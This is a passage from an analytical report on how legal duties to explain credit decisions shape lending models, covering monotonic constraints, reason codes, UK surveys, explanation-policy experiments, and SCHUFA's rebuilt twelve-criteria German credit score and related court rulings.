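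Lenders sometimes add inputs to a model so that they can give good reasons for its decisions. A lender might create one variable for customers with no balance on a type of account and another for those with a low balance, so that each group gets its own phrase. Before launch, lenders generate test letters for sample applicants. If the letters are unclear or inaccurate, lenders can adjust the model, the explanation method or the grouping of reasons.

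### From a clear reason to a changed model

Default risk can be higher for people with very few or very many credit lines (cards, loans and other accounts) than for people in between. Those with very few may have little experience of borrowing, and those with very many may be overextended. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and its model, free to learn any pattern, correctly predicts a default risk of 9% for people with zero or one line, 5% for those with two to five, and 13% for those with six or more. The lender refuses anyone above 8%, so it rejects the first and last groups.

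The lender now has to give the refused applicants a reason. "Number of credit lines" would probably be lawful, because the American commentary doesn't require a lender to say how a factor hurt the applicant. But half of these applicants have too few lines and half have too many, and the letter wouldn't tell them which. "Too many credit lines" would be clearer but false for half of them.

The developer can see the problem in a partial dependence plot, a graph of how the model's average prediction changes as one input changes. She might add a monotonic constraint, which prevents predicted risk from falling as the number of lines increases. The training algorithm can then no longer give the first group a higher risk than the second, so the best fit gives both groups their joint average, which is (200 × 9% + 600 × 5%) / 800 = 6%.

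| Credit lines | Applicants | Free model | With constraint | With two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 200 | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| 2–5 | 600 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 6 or more | 200 | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The lender can now truthfully cite too many credit lines whenever it refuses someone based on this input. However, it also approves the 200 people with few lines, about 18 of whom will default. In a real model, other inputs such as length of credit history would recover some of the lost information. Even so, FinRegLab warns that forcing a U-shape into a one-way relationship could make predictions worse when the U-shape makes intuitive sense.

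The developer can also replace the single input with two yes-or-no inputs, "fewer than two lines" and "more than five lines", as shown in the last column. The first adds four points of risk and the second adds eight. Each can only raise the risk, and each has its own phrase. Some lenders do create separate variables to distinguish "too few" from "too many". In this example, the resulting model makes the same predictions as the free model and leads to the same refusals.

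The wish for a clear reason changed the model in both cases, but only the constraint changed who got credit. Counting how many lenders use constraints or how many inputs they use would therefore be a poor way to tell whether explanation duties affect applicants.

The constraint might also have been a good idea for reasons unrelated to the letter. In another FinRegLab example, risk mostly falls as an input rises, except in one band of high values. That exception may be an accident of the data. Smoothing it away could make the model more reliable on new applicants, so a careful developer might do it even if no letter were required.

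### Scorecards, reason codes and one-way neural networks

Fair Isaac, now called FICO, was selling points-based scorecards to lenders by the end of the 1950s, but Congress didn't require lenders to give reasons for their decisions until 1976. The requirement therefore didn't lead to the invention of scorecards, but it may have made them harder for lenders to give up.

The 1982 methods in the official commentary suit scorecards well, because a lender only has to compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, rank the gaps, and look up the reason codes for the largest. Some lenders now measure the gap from the maximum possible points instead, so they don't have to redo the comparison whenever they move their cutoff. This can change the order of the reasons. The applicant in the first example had 20 points for balances and 30 for length of history, and balances came first. If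 the maximum were 60 for balances and 75 for history, the gaps would be 40 and 45, and history would come first.

This simplicity limited what the models could capture. Developers of traditional models try to avoid strongly correlated inputs because it is hard to tell how much each one contributes, but most of the information in a credit file is correlated. FinRegLab describes a resulting tension between regulatory transparency and predictive accuracy. When a factor matters only for certain customers, a lender can build separate scorecards for different groups. Each scorecard still adds up points, but most lenders who do this have fewer than a dozen groups, so they capture only the most obvious differences.

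Neural networks capture many more such differences, but an ordinary network may treat the same input as good for one applicant and bad for another. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, patented a way to build a network in which each input can push the score in only one direction. It marketed the resulting product, NeuroDecision, as able to produce reason codes. The general idea is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, where the predicted risk is

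$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\, g(h_k), \qquad h_k = \sum_i w_{ki}x_i$$

Here the x's are the inputs, the h's are the latent features, the w's and v's are weights that the network learns, and g is a function that always increases. The effect on risk of a small increase in input i is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k v_k\, g'(h_k)\, w_{ki}$$

Because g always increases, g′ is positive. If the developer also keeps every product of weights v_k w_ki for that input at zero or above, every term is zero or more, and raising the input can never lower the risk. If the input is card balances, the reason "balances too high" then gives the correct direction of the effect for every applicant. The size of the effect can still depend on the applicant's other inputs, so the network keeps some of its advantage over a scorecard.

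The link between the duty to explain and the model's design is unusually direct here, because Equifax was selling reason codes as part of its product. O'Shaughnessy likewise writes that the American rules have created a market for algorithmic tools designed to satisfy Regulation B. Whether those tools made credit models simpler depends on what they are compared with. A one-way network is simpler than an unrestricted one, but a lender that switched from a scorecard to a one-way network would have ended up with a more complex model.

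### Other reasons to keep models simple

Banks and non-bank lenders owe refused applicants the same notices, so if notices alone determined how many inputs a lender used, the two groups should use similar numbers. FinRegLab reports that some credit models use dozens or hundreds of inputs while others use thousands, and that non-banks "may be more likely" to use thousands. It makes this remark tentatively, without a count of non-bank models, in a document based on the experience of large banks. If non-banks do tend to use more inputs, something besides the text of the notice rules must explain the difference.

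The notice rules may still have an effect. Both groups might use even more inputs if they didn't have to send notices, and comparing lenders who all have the same duty can't rule that out. The duty may also affect banks more, which face the closest supervision, although the CFPB examines some non-banks too, including auto lenders.

The most obvious other cause is the guidance on model risk that American regulators have issued to banks since 2011. Model risk is the danger of losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or misused. The main document, SR 11-7, is not binding and sets no limit on complexity. O'Shaughnessy describes its guiding principle as "effective challenge", which means that independent and qualified people must be able to criticise a model and have their criticism acted on. In practice, a bank's validators ask whether the relationships in a model make sense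 and whether its complexity is justified. Some banks also require developers to build a traditional model, so that validators can see how much the complex one adds.

Banks also worry about overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in past data that won't recur. Fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide fall behind on their loans, and most banks aim for far lower default rates, so models have few defaults to learn from. A bank with 20,000 past loans and a 3% default rate has only 600 defaults. If it tests 2,000 inputs that have nothing to do with default, and keeps any whose apparent link to default would arise by chance only 1% of the time, it would keep about 20 of them.

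Every input also costs money, because the bank has to check the quality of its data during development and for as long as the model is in use. Developers often stop adding inputs once the improvement in accuracy becomes negligible, which is sensible whether or not the bank has to explain its decisions.

Similar caution exists in Britain, where the American notice rules don't apply. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reported that cautious risk departments and traditional methods of validating models were slowing AI adoption. The roundtables covered regulated firms' use of AI in general, so they don't show how much of the caution concerned lending.

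These causes overlap so much that removing one might change nothing. A bank might put a monotonic constraint on card balances because it wants clear letters, because its validators find the opposite pattern implausible, and because the constraint reduces overfitting. If Congress repealed the notice duty, the other two reasons would remain. Bankers who say they simplify models so that they can explain them may therefore be telling the truth, even if they would have done much the same without the legal duty.

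How lenders treat debt-to-income ratios is a better test of the notices' effect than larger simplifications, such as shallow trees and short lists of inputs, which banks have many other reasons to make. Traditional models often use the ratio, so validators have no obvious objection to it, and splitting it in two does not reduce the number of inputs. FinRegLab says that lenders may avoid compound inputs to simplify disclosure, and the same goes for creating separate variables for "too few" and "too many" credit lines. It is hard to see why a lender would make either change unless someone was going to read the reasons. Neither change need have much effect on who gets credit.

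### Leaving the complex model in place

A lender can also arrange its process so that the reasons it gives seldom have to come from the complex model. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and their supervisors, describes two banks that used AI in consumer credit alongside traditional rule-based systems. One bank's model marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for staff. The bank did not show those employees in detail how the model worked, because it feared they would game it.

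Both banks had to follow lending standards whatever the AI indicated, and they based most refusals on those standards. A bank that refuses an applicant because their income is too low under the standards can truthfully say so without explaining any machine learning. The banks might also use AI to find profitable customers whom their traditional systems would have turned down, as long as the standards allowed the loan. If they used it only to add approvals, they would have no new refusals to explain.

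This arrangement doesn't fit neatly into either of the main views, because the duty to explain hasn't simplified the model and the bank hasn't made up a convenient explanation. But the arrangement does limit what the model can do, and it works only while the rules decide most cases. FinRegLab expects machine learning to let lenders drop some of the rules they now apply on top of their scores, because the model can take the same factors into account. As that happens, more refusals will come from the model itself, and the lender will have to explain them.

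### Surveys of model choice

The best figures on which models financial firms use come from Britain. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than three times the share of the next most common type. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and more than half used three or more. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs, and Shapley values (64%).

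These firms appear to have chosen complex models and added explanations afterwards, but the survey covered every use of AI in finance, and retail banking accounted for only 11% of them. A bank that lends using an old scorecard may not have thought of it as AI and so may not have reported it. The 32% could also include boosted models with shallow trees and monotonic constraints, which are much easier to explain than boosted models without these restrictions.

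British firms, which must follow the UK's version of the GDPR, named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. That category includes the rules on automated decisions along with all other rules on handling personal data, so the finding doesn't measure how much explanation requirements matter.

The newest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Adoption had risen from 75% of firms to 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The remaining figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the whole survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed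 a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

If the same is true of credit models, many lenders can't respond to an explanation duty by limiting tree depth or dropping inputs, because they don't build the model. They can only switch suppliers or ask for changes. The duty would then affect model design mainly through a few vendors, as with Equifax. A firm that barely understands a model it bought would also struggle to notice when the supplied reasons are wrong.

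In another survey, conducted by FT Longitude in June and July 2026, 63% of 300 banking executives in 31 countries said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, sponsored the research. Executives who would consider the trade also won't necessarily make it. Still, the result suggests that many executives don't value transparency for its own sake, so if their credit models stay simple, outside pressure or practical difficulty is probably responsible.

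### Experiments with explanation policies

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from other influences, but the two most relevant ones left the choice of model largely untested. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024), Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues had two undergraduates spend ten weeks designing a policy. A sociology student wrote the rules, and a computer science student tried to comply with them. Each had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers. After a week of background reading, they went through seven weekly rounds of drafting, complying and criticising, using examples such as heart disease, breast cancer and loan defaults.

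The engineering student sometimes tried to defeat the policy. In one round, she trained a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on unbalanced data that biased it. She then explained that the model weighted age heavily in patients over 50 and lightly in younger ones because older people have higher rates of sepsis. The policy side sensed something was wrong and asked questions that exposed the bias. Nahar and her co-authors took this as a hopeful sign that regulators may recognise bad explanations even when they can't define good ones. But the two sides met twice a week and the engineer answered every question, which is much more access than a refused borrower gets.

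In another round, the explanation changed while the application stayed the same. The first explanation for the heart disease predictor named age and sex as key factors. A later one added a chart that also showed the contribution of blood cholesterol, and the policy side preferred it because patients can do something about their cholesterol. The chart still showed age and sex, so nothing was hidden. In a letter with room for only a few reasons, the same preference could mean leaving out a factor that mattered more.

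The models were random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks, none of them interpretable without extra tools. The experiment therefore can't show whether a policy would have led the engineer to choose a simpler model. It also involved only two students, and its findings are presented as hypotheses for later studies.

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) followed it with a much larger test in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. They gave 194 graduate students, most with some data science experience, a finished neural network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. The students had to write explanations for nurses and patients. In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy, which differed in length and stated purpose. The wording made very little difference, and many students said they had complied when they plainly hadn't. In the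 second, 70 students received the same detailed policy and knew that their grade depended on following it.

Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement the researchers checked, but it didn't make the explanations much more useful. The researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations of individual results required machine learning expertise in the first experiment, and 86% in the second. Even when graded, only 20% of students reported which personal data the system had used. One student complained that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" rather than documentation.

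This is fairly good evidence that enforcement matters more than wording, and that people under pressure may satisfy a rule's text without serving its purpose. It is weaker evidence about lenders, because the students had about eight hours, no contact with patients and no power to change the model. A lender's developers have more time and can change the model when the explanation comes out badly.

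### What a better comparison would need

O'Shaughnessy writes that the American rules have "strongly shaped" the use of algorithms in lending and may lead creditors to prefer interpretable models. He relies on earlier literature, policy records and interviews. Neither he nor FinRegLab compares the models that lenders build with and without a duty to explain decisions.

O'Shaughnessy also quotes a CFPB remark from the first Trump administration that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the adoption of AI in credit underwriting. This differs from the effect the duty's supporters have in mind. A lender that avoids complex models because it doesn't know what the law requires may adopt them as soon as a regulator reassures it, even if the duty hasn't changed.

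If lenders loosened their constraints or added inputs after the CFPB withdrew its strict circulars in May 2025, the withdrawal is only one possible cause. The CFPB was also reducing enforcement at the time, explanation tools were improving, and in March 2026 officials said that new model-risk guidance on AI might follow.

Europe may eventually provide better evidence, because the national laws that implement the new Consumer Credit Directive can differ in detail and timing, but the directive's duties are too recent for lenders to have redesigned their models in response and for anyone to have measured the result. For now, the clearest case of a model changing after a legal ruling is in Germany, where SCHUFA has rebuilt its credit score around twelve published criteria.

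## Germany's credit score rebuilt around twelve published criteria

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people (Jäger, 2026, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*), and some 11,000 companies consult it before they lend money, sign up a phone customer or let someone pay by invoice. In March 2026 it introduced a score that people can calculate for themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). The new score adds up points for twelve published criteria, whereas the old system drew on more than 250.

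### What consumers could see before

SCHUFA used to calculate six industry scores, for sectors such as banking, telecoms and retail. According to a 2025 Handelsblatt article republished by the trade association BIIA, people who requested their data free of charge received a different figure, the basic score, which SCHUFA did not show to companies. Even a perfect explanation of the basic score would therefore have explained a number that no company used. In *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, the law professor Blasek (2025) gives an example in which the free report contains a basic score of 99.62%, while a paid report lists 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail order.

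The mathematics was not the main obstacle. SCHUFA named methods such as logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n$$

Here p is the probability that the person pays, the x's are the criteria and the β's are their weights. Anyone with the weights could see what each criterion contributed, but in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepted that the weights were trade secrets.

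SCHUFA could therefore have kept a model of this kind and published the weights, but it chose to build one with fewer criteria. A list of 250 criteria would have been of little use to most people, and Blasek quotes SCHUFA as saying that it had over 100 criteria that were partly hard to explain.

### Twelve criteria and one person's score

A hypothetical woman moved to Germany for a job four months ago. She opened her first German current account and credit card in the same week, and then got a mobile phone contract. She has never borrowed money or missed a payment. The table gives Jäger's list of the criteria, taken from SCHUFA's website on 19 March 2026, and the last column shows the woman's points.

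| Criterion | Possible points | Full points for | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none on record | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | a very old contract | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | a very old card | 0 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | none, or one over two years old | 36 |
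| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | none | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | none or one | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | no loan, or three years at most | 61 |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | a loan properly repaid | 9 |
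| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | having one | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | a completed check | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **655** |

The example assumes that a brand-new account and card earn the minimum. The 82 points come from Blasek's 2025 slides on the planned model. SCHUFA counts several inquiries or new contracts within 28 days as one, and one lowers the score by 35 points. If she had opened three accounts or cards over three months, she would have earned no points for that criterion and scored 573.

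She is 344 points short of the maximum, none of them because of a late payment. The three criteria that reward long histories account for 244 of those points, the missing mortgage for 55, the new account and card for 35, and never having repaid a loan for 10.

A person who has just settled a default loses 164 points. The loss falls to 129 after one year and 112 after two, and can last up to three years. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company about it.

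The points explain the score exactly because the model has no interactions. Moving house lowers a person's score by the same number of points whether or not she has just taken out a loan. The Shapley value of each criterion is her points for it minus the reference group's average. Her "main" reason still depends on what her score is compared with. Compared with a perfect score, her biggest loss is the 94 points for time at her address, but compared with other people who moved recently, she might lose no points on that criterion.

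She can know exactly how her score was calculated without knowing whether she will get what she applied for. A phone company may accept a score of 655 that a lender would reject, and neither has to publish its cutoff.

### How far the law caused the change

SCHUFA says its transparency campaign began in 2022, before the EU Court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) supports that date. It describes a new logo, a new website and an online simulator meant to explain the score, though the reporter thought it was superficial. Blasek traces the campaign to a 2018 report by a consumer advisory council and to SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, who took office around 2020.

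The simulator explained SCHUFA's scoring without changing it, and the rebuilt model came later, under much greater legal pressure. In February 2024 the government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which would have made credit bureaus disclose the data behind a score and the weights of the criteria that influenced it most. The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, but Blasek considered the direction of the law unavoidable and thought SCHUFA had to change course. In April 2025 LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) went further. It requires a credit bureau to explain which inputs affected a score and with what weight, and rejects trade secrecy as a defence. According to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2505210001*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recent court rulings had ended legal certainty for bureaus, companies and consumers.

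This sequence suggests that SCHUFA would have offered some explanations without a legal duty, and that the law made it much harder to do so while keeping the old model. The dates don't prove this. SCHUFA originally planned to introduce the new score in late 2025, so development must have started well before then, possibly before the EU Court ruled.

The law can't explain the whole redesign either. SCHUFA says it replaced the previous scores because they dated from 2016 and no longer fitted how people borrow and shop, and because people want transparency and control over their data. Some of the changes clearly follow from the first reason. Comparison websites had been triggering credit inquiries whenever someone looked for a new card, so SCHUFA cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old bank score to about 20%, which matches the 216 of 999 points for the two inquiry criteria in the table.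 A bureau with no duty to explain its scores might have made the same change.

But the wish to update an old model doesn't explain why SCHUFA cut more than 250 criteria to twelve. None of the published drafts or rulings required so few. SCHUFA seems to have found it easier to drop criteria than to explain them, much as supporters of explanation duties predict. Birkholz also said that SCHUFA doesn't use complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. Comparing the old and new scores can't detect that effect, since neither uses such a model.

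### Whether the new score predicts default as well

In explaining the change, SCHUFA gives no figures for how well the old and new scores predict default. There is some indirect evidence that the new score is not much worse. About two-thirds of SCHUFA's largest customers had agreed to switch by the autumn of 2025, according to the Handelsblatt article, and both they and the German banks that own most of SCHUFA would have had good reason to object to a much worse score. But a bank can also check an applicant's income and spending, so it can tolerate a weaker outside score better than a phone company can.

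A direct test would apply the old and new scores to the same past customers and count how many of the people who later defaulted were ranked near the bottom by each score. But the new score both uses fewer criteria and reflects newer behaviour, so it could beat the 2016 scores even if using fewer criteria made it less accurate. To measure that loss, SCHUFA would have to fit a model with all 250 criteria to the same recent data.

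Publishing the criteria could also make the score less accurate over time, because some ways of protecting points don't improve people's ability to repay, such as keeping an unused credit card because of its age or staying with an expensive bank to avoid opening a new account. Rudin, however, expects people's attempts to raise their scores to do little harm. Blasek worries that the score could discourage people from switching providers, even though competition policy usually encourages switching.

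### Complaints since the launch

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that local advice centres recorded between March and May. Many of the people had lost their good rating when the scoring system changed, even though their finances had stayed the same. One man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds objected to his score of 695. Another said the old system had upgraded him a day before the new one sharply lowered his score.

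The advice centres write up cases because they are striking, and vzbv says the cases can't be used to infer how common such problems are. SCHUFA introduced the new score for a large part of the population at once, so most people could be satisfied even if thousands complained. The cases still help show what a published formula can and can't explain.

Someone whose rating fell can calculate her new score exactly, but she can't work out why it differs from the old one, because the old weights are still secret. SCHUFA says the two scores aren't directly comparable, which is true but doesn't explain why her rating fell. Several people told the advice centres that SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general information or hadn't answered at all.

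Other complaints seem to come from people who understood the criteria quite well and disagreed with them. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others objected to losing points for changing banks, or for not having had a credit card for many years. Under the old system, they might never have known about these criteria. A duty to explain is supposed to bring about roughly this kind of scrutiny, though SCHUFA has so far defended most of the criteria. One exception is the treatment of people who change banks. Data protection rules can limit how long SCHUFA can use a contract after it ends, so a customer may lose the points earned from a long relationship. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

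The new score no longer uses a person's age or the location of their home, which Blasek welcomes. But a 22-year-old can't have a 15-year-old credit card, and one 22-year-old complained to an advice centre in Saxony about this kind of disadvantage. The three criteria based on length of history are worth up to 244 points, more than the 164-point range for payment defaults among people who get a score. The change resembles the earlier example of the lender that replaced profession with bank deposits. An important difference is that the length of a person's credit history may help predict risk in a way that age alone does not. A 50-year-old who has just arrived in Germany also loses the same points as a young person.

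SCHUFA responds to the charge that its score is unfair to young people by saying that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, and that a score can improve quickly. A fair comparison would also need the share of older people with such scores and the share of young people who default. A consumer advice centre calls the charge only partly right in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge*, published in August 2026.

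People can also use the published points to see how much a data error could lower their score. One man found the wrong length of residence in his file, and SCHUFA would correct it only if he bought an official certificate of registration. He could at least see that the error might affect his score by up to 94 points and judge whether the fee was worth it. The federal government says it has no information on how many entries in credit files are wrong.

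A deeper limit, according to Blasek, is that customers can't see the data that would justify large differences in points. They can see, for example, that three new accounts or cards within 28 days leave them with 82 points, while the same three spread over three months leave them with none. Blasek asks whether people have just moved from one black box to the next if SCHUFA can only answer by citing its statistics.

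### Scores that consumers do not see

SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, but this is true only when the company uses the new score. About a quarter of SCHUFA's customers used it at the launch, and SCHUFA was aiming for half by the end of 2026. Banks have until 2028 to switch. In the meantime, someone may calculate their new score correctly in the SCHUFA app and still be refused because of an old industry score. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticised this uncertainty about which score applies.

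At the end of September, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA would keep some of its other products. Since the summer of 2025 it has offered banks a separate mortgage score, which they were requesting about 300 times a week, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. This score uses different criteria and weights. Some large customers can also buy extra information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has or the size of their leasing commitments. More specialised models are due to follow, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026).

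SCHUFA denied breaking a promise, saying it had never announced that there would be only one score. It said the new score would replace the six industry scores by the end of 2028. This is a fair defence on whether it promised a single score, but according to IT Finanzmagazin, SCHUFA had also advertised "complete transparency" and the same score for everyone. The magazine had welcomed the new score, and it accepts that a bank shouldn't assess a 500,000-euro mortgage in the same way as a 5,000-euro loan. It objects that customers can't see the additional assessments as they can see the main one.

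Three hundred requests a week is about 15,600 a year, which is small for a bureau with 68 million people on file. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out. If use of the mortgage score spreads, everyday contracts will depend on a simple SCHUFA model that anyone can check, while some of the biggest decisions will depend on less visible ones. A refused mortgage applicant could then read an accurate explanation of a score that played no part in the refusal, which was also the problem with the old basic score.

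### The October 2026 rulings

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had scored them. The cases concerned SCHUFA's old model and information it had given in 2023. A higher regional court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose the weights of its criteria almost without conditions. The federal court overturned those judgments, and the Dresden court must now rehear the cases, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported.

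The rulings give people a right to detailed information about how their score was calculated only if a company relied decisively on the score in deciding about a contract. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called this a decision in favour of the data collectors. The headline of taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) was that SCHUFA must become more transparent, and both readings have some basis.

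The court made it easier for refused applicants to prove their case. An applicant normally can't see how a bank reached its decision, so she would struggle to show that the score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the court's solution the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a company an applicant's score and the company rejects her immediately afterwards, the court presumes that the score was the cause. The other side must then show otherwise.

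However, someone who wants to check the calculation before looking for a flat has no right to the details. Hubrig objects that people can now see how their score was calculated only after it has harmed them. American notices also come only after a refusal, but the lender must send them without being asked. In Germany, the refused customer has to suspect that the score was the reason and then ask SCHUFA for the details.

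The rulings may matter little for the public score, because SCHUFA already publishes more about it than they require. They could matter more for the mortgage score. Under the court's reasoning, a borrower whose application fails just after the bank receives that score should be able to use the same presumption. But few people are likely to do so, and a bureau has little reason to simplify a model because of a duty it seldom has to fulfil.

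### Section 37a

A new version of section 37a took effect on 20 November 2026. The federal government told parliament in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the new version contains detailed rules on transparency and on the kinds of data that bureaus may use to calculate scores. According to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026), the main change for the public is that SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most.

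The rules on data can change a model directly, because a bureau has to remove any input the law forbids. If the law only requires disclosure, the bureau can keep the input even if people complain. The transparency rules will probably change little about the main score, since SCHUFA published its criteria eight months before the rules took effect. The less visible products are a better test, but in June vzbv was still asking whether the section of the law would reliably cover all external credit scores.

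If SCHUFA publishes or simplifies its mortgage score, it will be hard to tell which law caused the change. Parliament passed section 37a as part of the act that implements the new Consumer Credit Directive, and the directive's own right to an explanation from the lender started to apply on the same day.

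## What simpler models cost and when concealment pays

A lender's motive to keep a complex model and give misleading explanations for its decisions depends on how much better that model predicts than an interpretable one. If the complex model would avoid 20 more bad loans a year, at a loss of $5,000 each, it would save the lender $100,000 a year, which hardly justifies the legal risk of sending applicants inaccurate explanations. If it would avoid 2,000 more, it would save $10 million a year, and the lender would have a strong motive to keep it and give explanations that merely sound acceptable.

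A small accuracy gap between simple and complex models doesn't remove every motive for concealment. An interpretable model can also include profession, and the lender may not want to print it in a letter. In that case, the relevant gap is between the model's accuracy with profession and without it.

### How much accuracy lenders give up

Most studies of credit models measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen past borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Researchers often call a difference of 0.01 one point. The AUC covers the whole ranking, so a lender can't tell from it alone how many bad loans its own cutoff would avoid.

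*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found one of the larger recent gaps in accuracy between simpler and more complex models. It used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights to avoid overfitting, had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792. In 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly than the regression.

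The network also produced a larger disparity for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group than the logistic regression did. Alcarva's disparate-impact ratio, which is that group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the group using the regression and 35% using the network. Neither model used sensitive attributes. One of the techniques he tried for reducing such disparities raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than the plain logistic regression's.

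Other recent results are closer. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary logistic regression (0.890), XGBoost (0.894) and a logistic regression that treats a customer's behaviour over time as a curve (0.900). The difference between the curve-based model and XGBoost was not statistically significant. The curve-based model did significantly better than the ordinary regression with daily data, but with month-end data it scored 0.892 and the advantage disappeared. So the improvement came mainly from more detailed data, which a fairly simple model could use.

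Older comparisons tend to favour complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained three to five AUC points. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which XGBoost and random forests, both built from many decision trees, consistently performed best.

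The largest of these datasets shows one of the smallest gaps. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) predicted default from about 300,000 American credit files with 518 inputs each. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.867 and logistic regression 0.863. One of their two neural networks did worse than the logistic regression, at 0.850.

Rudin claimed that simple models often match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, and this pattern fits that claim fairly well. A credit bureau's inputs already contain a lot of human work. "Percentage of accounts ever delinquent" summarises years of payments, so a logistic regression doesn't have to derive that summary from the raw payments. I expect larger gaps when a lender uses rawer data, when inputs matter mostly in combination, or when nobody has put much effort into the simple model. Alcarva's regression is a benchmark,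 and a developer who added the right inputs and combinations might have closed part of the six-point gap. Hybrid models partly automate this work. One method from 2022 adds useful splits from decision trees to a logistic regression as extra terms.

But a logistic regression with 518 inputs is interpretable only in a limited sense. Its formula is explicit but too long for anyone to keep in mind. Making a model understandable may mean reducing the number of inputs as well as changing the type of model, and these two changes can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

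### A regulator who sees only part of the model

Blattner and her co-authors also asked what a regulator should do when complex models do predict better. They modeled this as a game between a lender, who builds a scoring function, and a regulator, who can't fully understand it.

The regulator first announces which explanations of a scoring function she will accept. The lender then studies its data and chooses any function whose explanation meets her conditions. In the solved version of the model, the regulator knows as much as the lender about how applicants' data relate to repayment. Her only disadvantage is that she sees a short explanation of the lender's function instead of the function itself.

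The lender wants accurate predictions. The regulator wants them too, but in the main lending application she also dislikes differences between racial and ethnic groups. If y is 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, and f(x) is the predicted probability of repayment, their goals are

$$U_L(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]$$

$$U_R(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \text{majority}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \text{minority}]\big)$$

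The first term is the mean squared error. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the person repays and 0.81 if they default. The constant λ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap in average scores.

The explainer is a surrogate model. It takes a short list S of inputs and finds the weights β on them that best reproduce the lender's scores. The regulator can dictate those weights. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender's best response is then

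$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta_R + r_L(x)$$

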